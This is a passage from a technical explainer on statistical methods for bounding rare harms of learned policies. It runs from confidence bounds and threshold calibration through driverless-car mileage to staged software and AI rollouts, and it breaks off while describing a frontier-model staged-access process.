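If the true rate were above U, the probability of a result this good would be less than δ. With δ = 0.05, the previous section's 20 contacts in 1,000 trips give a U of 2.9%. The company could therefore deploy under a limit of 3%, which Hoeffding's bound of 5.9% and the empirical Bernstein bound of 4.1% would have ruled out. Those two formulas allow for any score within a known range, while Clopper-Pearson uses the fact that each trip scores exactly 0 or 1. Unlike the t-test, it also keeps the error rate at or below 5% at any sample size.

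With no contacts, the equation becomes (1 − U)ⁿ = δ. For δ = 0.05, the solution is very close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A limit of 1% therefore requires about 300 trips without a contact, and a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000. Each contact that occurs increases the number of trips required.

| Contacts during the test | Trips needed for a 1% limit | Trips needed for a 0.1% limit |
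|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 |

A good policy can easily fail the shortest test, which requires 299 trips without contact. A policy with a true contact rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing, and even one with a rate of 0.1% has only a 74% chance. The company would do better to plan about 1,950 trips and accept up to 12 contacts, because a policy with a rate of 0.5% would then pass about four times in five. It has to choose the plan before testing starts. If it tests at 299 trips and, whenever the policy fails, tests again at 473 and 628 trips, its chance of approving a policy with a true rate of 1% rises from 5% to about 9%.

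Labelling errors also make the count less reliable. If supervisors miss one contact in five, a bound of 1% on recorded contacts is a bound of 1.25% on actual ones. If a supervisor stops the robot just before it touches someone, the trip is recorded as clean unless the company counts such interventions as contacts.

### Choosing a threshold with Learn-then-Test

Often the company has to choose a setting as well as test it. Suppose a model scores each trip from 0 to 1 for how easy it looks, and the learned policy drives only the trips that score above a threshold. The incumbent drives the rest. A high threshold is cautious but leaves the learned policy with little to do. *Learn then Test* (2021) describes a way to choose the threshold from labelled outcomes while keeping the chance of an unsafe choice at or below δ:

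1. Before looking at the outcomes, fix a grid of thresholds and an order for testing them, usually from the most cautious to the least.
2. For the first threshold, calculate a p-value, which here is the probability of so few violations if the true rate were exactly at the limit.
3. If the p-value is at most δ, the threshold passes. Test the next one in the same way.
4. Stop at the first failure and return the last threshold that passed. If the first threshold fails, return none.

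Here is how this might go with 2,000 supervised trips, a limit of 1% and δ = 0.05.

| Threshold | Trips above it | Contacts | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 0 | 0.018 | Pass |
| 0.8 | 800 | 2 | 0.013 | Pass |
| 0.7 | 1,200 | 5 | 0.020 | Pass |
| 0.6 | 1,600 | 11 | 0.13 | Fail |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | – | – | Not tested |

The company would use 0.7. At 0.6 the observed contact rate was 0.69%, which is below the limit, but not by enough to rule out chance.

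If the company divided δ equally among the five tests, as it might for a series of updates, each threshold would need a p-value of 0.01 or less to pass, and none of these would. The fixed order makes this division unnecessary. The procedure can return a threshold whose true rate is above the limit only if the first such threshold in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. Any order works if it is chosen before anyone sees the outcomes, though a poor order may end the search early. *Learn then Test* also describes a version with several starting points, which divides δ among them. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) applies the procedure to lists of recommendations, starting with short lists and lengthening them while the share of bad suggestions is provably under the limit.

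### Bounding the average with conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) needs fewer outcomes but gives a weaker guarantee. It picks the least cautious threshold for which

> ( total loss on the n labelled trips + B ) / ( n + 1 ) ≤ d

where the loss is a trip's cost at that threshold and B is the largest loss possible. Adding B amounts to assuming that the next trip will turn out as badly as it can. The expected loss on that next trip is then at most d.

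With a limit of 1% and a loss of 0 or 1, this method accepts a threshold after 99 clean trips, while Learn-then-Test needs 299. In 2,000 trips, it allows 19 contacts and Learn-then-Test allows 12. But the expected loss it limits is an average over the labelled trips as well as the next one. If a hundred companies each calibrated a threshold this way, their contact rates would average at most 1%, but many of the companies could be above 1%. With Learn-then-Test and δ = 0.05, no more than about five of the hundred would be expected to exceed the limit.

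The original theorem also requires that a more cautious threshold never increases the loss on any trip. This holds if caution means handing more trips to the incumbent and the company counts only the learned policy's contacts, but it may not hold if caution means braking sooner, because a robot that brakes for a pedestrian ahead can be hit by a cyclist behind. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) reviews one remedy, which replaces each trip's loss with the worst loss at that threshold or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee but overstates the risk. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof really depends on stability, meaning that one extra labelled example hardly changes the result of the calibration. A designer who can bound the instability can therefore still bound the average loss. Learn-then-Test has no such requirement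 because it tests each threshold separately.

### A certificate for training data

In *Certified Safety Curation*, published in September 2026, Haroon and Fleming use Learn-then-Test to select recorded episodes for a policy to imitate. They worked with fifteen simulated robot tasks, each with a pool of recorded episodes and a limit of 20 or 25 on cost. An episode counts as unsafe if its total cost exceeds the limit. The method never sees the costs themselves:

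1. A labeller compares 200 pairs of short clips and picks the safer one in each. A model learns from these choices to score individual states, and the average over an episode's states is the episode's score.
2. The labeller then answers one yes-or-no question about each of 200 randomly drawn episodes: did it exceed the limit?
3. Learn-then-Test uses those 200 answers to choose a threshold on the score. It starts with the top 15% of episodes and works down to the top 70%, testing whether at most a quarter of the selected episodes are unsafe (α = 0.25, with δ = 0.1).
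4. A new policy learns to imitate the selected episodes.

If the top 15% already fails, there is no certificate, and the policy imitates a cautious selection that the method marks as uncertified.

The method certified a selection on four of the fifteen tasks, but the resulting policies had average costs within the limit on twelve. Most of the safe policies therefore came from uncertified data. One reason for this gap is that the test counts an episode with a cost of 26 as unsafe when the limit is 25, although a few such episodes barely raise the average.

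The other reason is that only about 30 of the 200 labelled episodes fall in the top 15%, and the selection can pass only if no more than about four of those are unsafe. At α = 0.05 the method certified nothing on any task. This is unsurprising, because even 30 safe episodes out of 30 would give an upper bound of roughly 7%. Haroon and Fleming also calculated how many labels a task would need for an even chance of a certificate, which depends on the margin, or how far the unsafe share of the cleanest selection is below 25%.

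| Task | Margin, in percentage points | Labels for an even chance of a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 12.7 | 140 |
| Walker2d | 11.0 | 203 |
| CarGoal1 | 7.9 | 318 |
| HalfCheetah | 6.1 | 501 |
| CarGoal2 | 3.7 | 1,064 |

Halving the margin roughly triples the number of labels needed. On six of the fourteen tasks in this analysis, every selection was more than 25% unsafe, so no number of labels would have helped.

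A certificate is also less reassuring where certificates are rare. The guarantee limits the chance that the method issues a certificate *and* the certificate is wrong. In 2,000 repeated draws of labels per task and trained scorer, that chance never exceeded 7.8%, below the 10% that δ allows. But on Ant, a four-legged walking task, fewer than 1% of draws led to a certificate, and all of those certificates were wrong. On PointGoal1, 65% of draws led to a certificate, and about 7% of those certificates were wrong. Before relying on a certificate, a user should therefore use the same 200 labels to estimate how likely the method was to issue one.

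Most importantly, the certificate covers the training data, not the policy. On a swimming task, only 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe, yet the policy that imitated them had an average cost of 59 against a limit of 20. Haroon and Fleming also trained policies on only safe episodes, and those still exceeded the limit on three of the fifteen tasks. A policy trained by imitation makes small errors, which can lead it into situations the recorded robot never reached.

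The certificate is still useful because it is available before any policy exists and other training methods can use the same data. One established method exceeded the limit on the navigation tasks even with much lower cost targets. When retrained on the certified selections from the four tasks, it stayed within the limit in all 36 runs.

Bounding the cost of the policy itself requires running it, and the number of episodes needed depends on what the limit restricts. After 100 episodes without a violation, and with δ = 0.1, the Clopper-Pearson bound on the violation rate is 2.3%. A useful bound on average cost takes many more episodes, because the empirical Bernstein bound is loose in small samples. With costs of up to 1,000 per episode, it can't fall below about 71 after 100 episodes, nearly three times the limit of 25. Haroon and Fleming therefore ran 2,000 new episodes for each policy and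 certified the average cost on ten of the fifteen tasks. On one of the other five, the observed average was 18.4, but the bound was 26.1, which is above the limit.

All of this was done in simulation, with labels from the benchmark's own cost function. Mistakes in the clip comparisons made the scores worse without invalidating the certificates, but the 200 yes-or-no answers were always correct. A company whose supervisors sometimes misjudge a trip could not count on all its answers being correct.

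### Limits too small to verify

The same arithmetic requires a discouraging amount of data when the limit concerns deaths. Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied it to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

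That is the best case. If deaths do occur, or if the developer wants to show an improvement, the distances grow much longer.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', with no events in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% of its true value | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
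| Rate below human drivers', if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last figure for deaths rises to 215 billion miles if the improvement is 5% instead of 20%. The human rate would also change during such a test, as it has already fallen from 1.73 in 1994. By the rule of three, the EU's example of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour also requires a long test, with 30 million hours free of deaths. That would take 1,000 vehicles more than eight years if each drove ten hours a day.

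Software engineers had reached this conclusion long before. A commonly quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of operation. In the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure during a ten-hour flight would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years for the first failure.

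One proposed shortcut was to fix each bug as it appeared, plot the falling failure rate and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 after six fixes. The fitted curve implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Running several separately written programs in parallel doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can show by experiment that the programs fail independently at such low rates. Butler and Finelli did find an exception for slow systems with fast tests. If a system handles one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, about 1.3 years of testing is enough.

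Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record says about the future. Someone who starts with no opinion about a system, and has watched it run for t hours without failure, should believe that

> Pr( no failure in the next s hours ) = t / (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%. The observer must see a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of a billion more.

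Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether other evidence could fill the gap. If a development method has produced n successes in n projects, an observer with no prior opinion should estimate the chance that the next project succeeds as (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 90% after eight projects. Combining a good method with a long test without failures gives more confidence than either alone, but they found the improvement was not dramatic.

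Their discussion of repairs applies especially to learning systems. A fix can introduce a new fault, so engineers can only be confident in it after another long run without failure. If the delivery company retrains its policy after every contact, it has a new policy each time, and the old policy's clean trips count as evidence for the new one only to the extent that the two behave alike.

Extreme reliability is still hard to demonstrate through statistical testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recognises this difficulty but highly recommends such testing for its most critical software. Many limits require less extreme reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, showed that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and warned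 that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

### Starting from prior confidence

Before a self-driving car goes on the road, its developers have evidence from simulations, track tests and design reviews, which should reduce the number of miles they need. But a Bayesian calculation requires a complete prior distribution, and an expert can rarely justify one. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, studied an expert who can state only a single claim and their confidence in it. Conservative Bayesian inference builds on this idea by considering every prior distribution that fits the expert's statement and using the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

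Suppose an engineer at the delivery company has confidence θ that the learned policy's rate of serious injury is at most ε, and the limit is d. In the worst case, the rate is exactly ε if the engineer is right and only just above d if the engineer is wrong. After n trips without a serious injury, the confidence that the limit is met is then at least

> θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − d)ⁿ ]

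Let d be 0.1% and ε be 0.02%. An engineer who starts 90% confident needs about 930 clean trips to reach 95%. Starting from 80% takes about 1,950 trips, and starting from 50% takes about 3,700, which is more than the 3,000 needed under the rule of three. So the method can save a lot of testing, but only for an engineer who was already nearly convinced, and that earlier confidence needs its own justification.

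A researcher who reworked Kalra and Paddock's calculation with colleagues wrote in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, that the new reasoning was more realistic because every developer takes precautions before driving. The post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the result depends heavily on the initial confidence. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, a doctoral thesis that takes a similar approach, suggests that very pessimistic results can still serve as a warning to regulators when someone makes a bold claim on looser reasoning.

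### What 271 million driverless miles establish

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. The project has since become Waymo, and by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with an estimate of crashes by human drivers on similar streets in the same cities.

| Outcome | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
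|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Crashes with any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

These numbers are large enough to rule out chance. With three serious crashes, the exact 95% upper bound is about 7.8, less than a seventh of the human figure. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a lower rate for Waymo, with 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

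Individual cities can still have too few miles. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where its cars drove 8.6 million miles without one. By the rule of three, the upper bound there is 0.35 serious crashes per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22, so the Atlanta record alone is compatible with Waymo being worse than human drivers. In Los Angeles, 67 million miles without a serious crash give a bound of 0.045, well below the human rate of 0.15.

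The mileage has only just become large enough to draw any conclusion about deaths, which Waymo's comparison groups with serious injuries. At the US rate used in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, human drivers would have had about three fatalities in 271 million miles. Even a record with no deaths would give an upper bound of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human average, and a single death would raise it to 1.75.

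Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers may not take billions of miles, however. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 11 billion miles applies to a fleet that is 20% safer. A fleet with a true death rate 80% lower than that of human drivers would have about an 87% chance of no more than two deaths in 580 million miles, which would be enough to show that its rate was below the human average. Waymo's total was over 220 million miles in March 2026, according to Quartz (2026), and the company was adding around 50 million a quarter. At that pace it would reach 580 million around the end of 2027.

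Several features of the data limit how far the results extend. Analysts cited by Quartz say the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The human benchmark excludes motorways and, for minor injuries, includes a correction for crashes not reported to the police. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) found from state data that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. An empty car has no occupant to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver, so some of the reduction in injuries per mile may not come from better driving. The total mileage also combines many versions of the software, and the newest has driven only part of it.

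### Near misses as a substitute

If serious harm is too rare to count, a company can count something more common that tends to precede it. Shortly after the RAND report appeared, Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, proposed judging driverless cars by crashes instead of deaths. Seat belts and air bags will still keep most crashes from killing anyone, so fewer crashes should mean fewer deaths. On Bishop's reading of the RAND figures, a hundred cars could cover the necessary million miles in a year. Martyn Thomas replied in the same discussion that this holds only if the cars meet the same range of conditions as human drivers, and equally often.

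The argument rests on a simple identity:

> rate of serious harm = rate of near misses × share of near misses that end in serious harm

A road test measures the first factor. The second usually comes from the current system, on the assumption that it will be the same for the new one. Suppose the delivery company's current robots come within 20 centimetres of a person in 20% of trips and touch someone in 2%, so one near miss in ten ends in contact. The learned policy has near misses in only 5% of trips. If the same share ends in contact, its contact rate is 0.5%, within a limit of 1%. But if the learned policy drives faster and a third of its near misses end in contact, the rate is 1.7%. The company could record thousands of near misses without discovering the error, because counting near misses doesn't measure how many end in contact.

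Waymo's results suggest that the share of injury crashes involving a serious injury or death can change a great deal. It is about 6% for the crashes expected of human drivers and less than 2% for Waymo's. The two figures are not perfectly comparable, since only one of the human benchmarks is corrected for unreported crashes, but the gap is wide. Applying the human share to Waymo's injury crashes would have predicted about ten serious crashes instead of three. This error was on the safe side. If a system avoided minor bumps but occasionally failed to see a pedestrian at full speed, its near-miss record would look excellent until the first death, and the same method would predict too few serious crashes.

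Near misses are therefore most useful for finding trouble early. If the learned policy has more of them than the incumbent, the company has a reason to stop after a few hundred trips without waiting for anyone to be hurt. To approve a policy from near-miss counts, the company would also need independent evidence, such as the speed and distance in each event, that the new near misses are no more dangerous than the old ones. It should also keep the near-miss count out of the training objective, or the policy may learn to stay 21 centimetres away from people while passing them faster.

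## How does a staged rollout spend a risk budget?

To count contacts over 1,950 supervised trips, the delivery company has to let an unproven policy make those trips. If the policy has a contact in 2% of trips, as the incumbent does, the test causes about 39 contacts. If the rate is 20%, it causes about 390. A staged rollout reduces this danger by giving the learned policy a small share of the trips at first, while the incumbent drives the rest. The company compares the two before deciding how large the next share should be. Online services divide their users in the same way, and a building operator can divide sites or hours.

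The risk budget is the total harm that a rollout may cause before it must stop, whereas the limit, d, caps a rate. Suppose the company allows 20 contacts more than the incumbent would have caused. If the incumbent's contact rate is 2%, a policy with a rate of 4% causes two extra contacts per hundred trips. It can run for about 1,000 trips before using up the budget, even though it breaks a 1% limit from the start. Staying within the budget therefore doesn't show that the policy meets the limit, and the company still needs an upper confidence bound to show that.

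### What to choose before the first trip

The company should settle five things in advance, because someone who has already seen 18 extra contacts can easily find reasons why the budget should have been 30.

| Choice | What it controls | The delivery company's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Budget, B | Total extra harm the rollout may cause | 20 contacts beyond the incumbent's rate |
| Tolerance, δ | Accepted probability of using up the budget | 5% |
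| First-stage size | Exposure before there are any results | 365 trips |
| Stage length | Time for data to arrive and harm to appear | One week |
| Stopping rule | Which results halt the rollout | Halt when no further trip fits in the budget |

Like d, B and δ are judgements about acceptable harm. Once the company has made them, a formula can supply the size of every stage. A person or an automated system must also carry out the stopping rule. *Advancing safe deployment practices* describes how Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, triggers automatic actions and alerts when health metrics worsen at any stage.

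### The risk-of-ruin design

Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, worked out how to size each stage so that the rollout is unlikely to use up its budget, which they call ruin. They define the cost of a stage as the sum, over everyone who receives the new version, of

> harm with the new version − harm with the old version

and require that

> Pr( total cost over all stages < B ) ≥ 1 − δ

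(They write losses as negative numbers, so B is negative in their paper.)

Nobody can directly observe how much extra harm the learned policy causes. If a robot under the learned policy brushes against a pedestrian, no one knows whether the incumbent would have done the same on that trip. The company has to estimate the total extra harm by comparing trips under the two policies, and it should assign trips at random so that neither policy gets the easier streets.

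The design gives each stage its own tolerance, δ₁, δ₂ and so on. If the budget has survived up to stage t, it must survive that stage with probability at least 1 − δₜ. These probabilities multiply, so the condition for a rollout with T stages is

> (1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂) … (1 − δ_T) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 5% and ten equal stages, each stage gets about 0.51%. A company that doesn't know how many stages it will need can use a shrinking series that Li and colleagues suggest. The first stage gets 3.1%, the second 0.77% and the third 0.34%, and the overall tolerance never exceeds 5% however long the rollout lasts.

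Before each stage, the company combines a prior guess about the learned policy with the results so far. This gives a posterior distribution for the average extra harm per trip, with mean μ and standard deviation τ. In a simplified version that treats the incumbent's contact rate as known, a stage of m trips fits in the budget if

> cost so far + mμ + z × √( m²τ² + mσ² ) ≤ B

where σ² is the variance from trip to trip and z is 2.57 for a stage tolerance of 0.51%. The company runs the largest m that satisfies this, up to half of the available trips. If not even one trip fits, the incumbent drives them all.

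The two terms under the square root explain why the first stage has to be small. Luck on individual trips partly evens out, so its standard deviation, σ√m, grows more slowly than the size of the stage. But if the policy is worse than the company thinks, it is worse on every trip, so that uncertainty, mτ, grows in proportion to the size of the stage. The company can reduce τ only by collecting data.

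Suppose the company's prior guess is a contact rate of 2%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The formula then allows 365 trips in the first stage. The incumbent would have caused about 7.3 contacts in that many trips. The result of the first stage determines the size of the second.

| Contacts in the first 365 trips | Budget used, out of 20 | Largest second stage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −3.3 | 2,040 trips |
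| 7 | −0.3 | 1,000 trips |
| 15 | 7.7 | 210 trips |
| 22 | 14.7 | 40 trips |
| 28 | 20.7 | None |

With four contacts, the company has more budget than it started with, because the formula adds the 3.3 contacts that the policy seems to have prevented. This is questionable when the harm is physical, since people hurt by later trips gain nothing from the contacts prevented on earlier ones. If the company doesn't count the prevented contacts, it can still run about 1,700 trips.

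The table uses the larger of the incumbent's trip-to-trip variance and the observed variance. Li and colleagues estimate the variance from the earlier stages. This is risky for rare harms because, as with the t-test, a stage without contacts gives an estimated variance of zero.

The normal distribution also understates the chance of a few very costly events. When such events are possible, Li and colleagues propose a version based on an inequality that holds for any distribution with a finite variance. At a stage tolerance of 0.51%, this version requires a margin of 13.9 standard deviations instead of 2.57, which would cut the company's first stage from 365 trips to about 50.

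### How the design performed

Li and colleagues ran the main version 5,000 times in each of five simulated settings, with ten stages of 500 users, a budget of 500 and a tolerance of 5%. In four settings the effect of the release stayed constant. Outcomes were normally distributed in two of these, binary in another and heavy-tailed in the last. The rollout used up its budget in about 1.2% of runs, well under the tolerance, so the design was more cautious than it had to be, and extra caution delays good releases. The paper describes the average effect as a benefit of 1 per user, but its listed values for two of the settings give a loss of 1. A loss fits the results better, because a beneficial release would almost never exhaust the budget.

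In the fifth setting, the effect worsened from stage to stage and the guarantee failed. The formula sizes each stage from earlier results, so the groups it allowed were too large for the harm that followed. The delivery company could easily have the same problem, because it would naturally start in quiet suburbs and move to the town centre, where driving is harder, once the policy had done well. It could avoid this by including trips from every district in the first stage, or by treating the town centre as a new rollout with its own prior guess.

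A release can also improve as engineers fix it. In another simulation, the release was harmful at first and became beneficial after several stages. Holding back part of the risk budget during the early stages made the whole rollout faster, because enough budget was left to expand quickly once the release improved.

Li and colleagues also examined a real six-stage release at LinkedIn, where data scientists had chosen the stages without an explicit budget. For privacy reasons, Li and colleagues had only averages and variances for each stage, so they simulated individual users and scaled the population down by a factor of 10,000. The actual schedule roughly matched what their design would have produced with a budget of 1,500 and a tolerance of 1%, if only 400 of the budget was available in the early stages. They conclude that a budget can be inferred from an existing schedule. Other combinations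 of budget and tolerance might fit about as well, so the match doesn't show what the staff had in mind. But an inferred budget can still alert managers to a risk they may never have meant to accept. If the delivery company habitually starts with 1,000 trips, for example, the simplified formula implies a budget of about 53 extra contacts.

### Why repeated looks mislead

Companies usually check the results before a stage ends, but an ordinary statistical test isn't valid if they repeat it every day. Suppose the learned policy is exactly as safe as the incumbent, and the company tests for a difference at ten equally spaced points, each time with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%.

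Checking the results repeatedly also makes it easier to miss harm. If the company expands the rollout on the first day that the contact rate looks acceptable, it could expand a dangerous policy because of one day's chance result.

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed sequential tests, which stay valid however often people look. Suppose the company wants to distinguish a tolerable contact rate of 1% from an excessive one of 3%. It starts with even odds and updates them after every trip:

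- After a trip without contact, it multiplies the odds in favour of 1% by 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02.
- After a trip with contact, it multiplies them by 0.01/0.03, which divides them by three.
- If the odds reach 20 to 1 in favour of 1%, it expands the rollout. If they reach 20 to 1 in favour of 3%, it stops. Otherwise it continues.

A policy needs 147 trips without contact for the odds in favour of a 1% contact rate over a 3% rate to reach 20 to 1, and each contact adds about 54 more trips. If the true rate is 3% or higher, the average of these odds never rises above its starting value of 1. The chance that they ever reach 20 to 1 is therefore at most 1 in 20, whether the company checks them once a month or after every trip.

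*SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018), named for speed, quality and risk, describes how LinkedIn built a test of this kind into its rollouts. Each day, an algorithm compares two hypotheses, that a larger stage would be tolerable and that it would be too risky. It recommends expanding when the odds favor the first by 5 to 1, and stopping when they favor the second by 100 to 1. LinkedIn accepted up to a 20% chance of expanding a change that was too risky, but only a 1% chance of blocking a tolerable one. Xu and colleagues justify this on the grounds that LinkedIn can identify bad experiments quickly. A company whose mistakes injure people would do better to reverse the two figures.

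Two further features make the method less suitable for physical harm. Experimenters can label a change low-risk in advance, which favors the tolerable hypothesis from the start. If the test is still undecided after seven days, the algorithm treats the change as having no effect and recommends expansion. But when a harm is rare, the test may be undecided just because there were too few users.

### Ramp schedules at LinkedIn

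SQR calculates the risk of a stage as

> relative change in a metric × share of users the change affects × share of those users in the stage

The staff responsible for each metric set a tolerance, which is the most damage any one experiment may do to that metric in a day. Suppose a change makes the app crash 10% more often and affects 20% of users. In a 10% stage, the risk is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.2%, and in a 25% stage it is 0.5%. With a tolerance of 0.25%, the rollout can go to 10% but not to 25%. The formula uses minimum values for both the share of users affected and the share in the stage, so that a very harmful change doesn't pass just because few people see it.

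This tolerance applies to each day separately. A change that does slightly less damage than the tolerance allows can continue for weeks, because no check adds up the damage across days. Li and colleagues introduced a budget shared across all stages partly to address this problem.

LinkedIn developed SQR mainly to save time. It ran over 5,000 experiments a year, and an average one went through four stages of about six days each. Many staff believed that a small stage was always safer, but it can lose more money than a large one if it runs longer. Xu and colleagues give the example of a change that reduces revenue by 1%. Running it for two weeks at 10% of users is equivalent to 1.4 days of full traffic (14 × 10%), which is still too little to detect the loss. Running it for two days at 50% is equivalent to only 1.0 day and is enough to detect it. An even split between the old and new versions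 gives the most precise comparison, so SQR moves to 50% as soon as the risk looks tolerable and stays there for at least a week.

That reasoning works for small losses that a company can absorb. Expanding the delivery robots' policy straight to 50% of trips to save time would be reckless, because a policy with a 20% contact rate would do most of its damage before anyone reacted.

To evaluate SQR, Xu and colleagues replayed 484 past experiments. After one simulated day at 5% of users, the algorithm recommended expanding 58% of them, and in every case it made the same recommendation with a week's data. In a replay of whole rollouts, 71% of the experiments reached 50% of users, in about half the time they had originally taken. The other 29% looked too risky at some earlier stage. But the sample included only experiments that had actually spent at least a week at 50%, so it left out any that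 staff had stopped early because of serious harm. A week's data also can't show whether the changes caused harm later.

LinkedIn monitors over a hundred metrics in most experiments. SQR lets a rollout expand if no metric shows excessive risk and at least 80% of them look tolerable. The rollout can therefore expand while up to 20% of the metrics have too little data to decide either way. If one of the delivery company's metrics were serious injuries, it would probably be undecided at every early stage, and this rule would still let the rollout continue.

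### Microsoft's rings

LinkedIn picks the users for each stage at random. Microsoft instead starts with its own staff and moves outwards through groups it calls rings, as Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2019) describe in *Safe Velocity: A Practical Guide to Software Deployment at Scale*. Within each ring, a random selection of users gets the new version and the rest keep the old one.

| Ring | Users | Usual length | Main condition for passing | Smallest change it can usually detect |
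|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and staff volunteers | Under 100 to several hundred | Up to a week | No serious bug that worsens a key metric by over 10% | About 10% |
| Other staff | Hundreds to thousands | Up to a week | The same, and no drop in use | About 10% |
| Outside volunteers | Tens to hundreds of thousands | 2–4 weeks | The feature works as hoped and harms no key metric | 1–3% |
| Everyone | Hundreds of thousands to millions | 2–4 weeks or longer | Overall improvement | 0.5% or less |

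The last column follows from the number of users. To have an 80% chance of detecting a relative change Δ in a metric with mean μ and variance σ², each group needs about

> n = 16σ² / (Δ²μ²)

For a contact rate of 2%, σ²/μ² is 49. The delivery company therefore needs roughly 780 trips per group to detect a doubling of the rate, and 78,000 to detect a 10% increase. Its first stage of 365 trips can reveal a very large increase but not a moderate one.

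Running a small ring for longer helps little, because mostly the same people come back. In Microsoft's innermost ring, a second week added only about 20% more users and lowered the smallest detectable change from 10% to 8%. Xia and colleagues therefore recommend moving to the next ring after a week without problems.

They checked this advice against hundreds of rollouts of Microsoft Office in 2018. In the two staff rings, 35% of rollouts significantly changed at least one guardrail metric (a measure, such as the crash rate, that a release isn't supposed to worsen). In 79% of those cases, the change showed up within three days. About 30% of rollouts in the two outer rings also changed a guardrail metric, mostly by less than 10%. Some of these changes may have been improvements or false alarms, but the staff rings can't reveal every effect of a release.

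Staff and volunteers also differ from ordinary users. In 2017 Microsoft tried a new default layout for Word on Android phones, and most of the volunteers who gave feedback loved it. But measured engagement rose only among the 30% of users who edited documents. It fell among those who just read them, and the team redesigned the feature. Starting with volunteers is ethically better because they have agreed to take part, but the delivery company can't ask every pedestrian for consent. If it tests its robots on its own campus, the people there will soon learn to step around them.

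### Harms that a rollout can miss

The most obvious gap in a staged rollout is that it can miss rare harms. If one trip in a thousand causes a serious injury, the company needs about 16,000 trips per group to detect a doubling of that rate, by the formula above. It could complete several stages without an injury, but by the rule of three, 2,000 injury-free trips rule out only rates above about 0.15%.

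Delayed harms can appear after the rollout is over. Suppose a driving style wears down the robots' brakes, and contacts begin to rise after three months. A rollout with ten one-week stages would put the whole fleet under the learned policy before then. Xu and colleagues describe an optional long-term holdout for effects that change over time, in which about 5% of users keep the old version for a month or more. The holdout gives the company a later comparison, but the other 95% already have the new version. To limit exposure to a delayed harm, the company has to lengthen the early stages.

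Comparing the learned policy with the incumbent can miss harms that spill over from one to the other. Li and colleagues assume that one user's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, but robots under the learned policy may crowd a pavement and force the incumbent's robots to squeeze past them. The contact rate might then rise from 2% to 3% for both, and the comparison would show no difference even though contacts had increased by half. Other harms depend on how many robots follow the learned policy. A short cut past a school may be safe when 5% of the robots use it and dangerous when all of them do. Assigning whole districts to one policy or the other would expose more of these effects but leave far fewer independent units to compare.

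Developers also can't count harms that a rollout's metrics don't record. In 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model passed its tests but proved harmful.

### Staged access to frontier models

Developers of the most capable AI models stage access by setting as well as by number of users. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI divides the process into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards:

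1. In research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolated environments.
2. Before staff can use it for ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and how easy it is to monitor. Some of these tests replay recorded sessions from Codex, the company's coding assistant.
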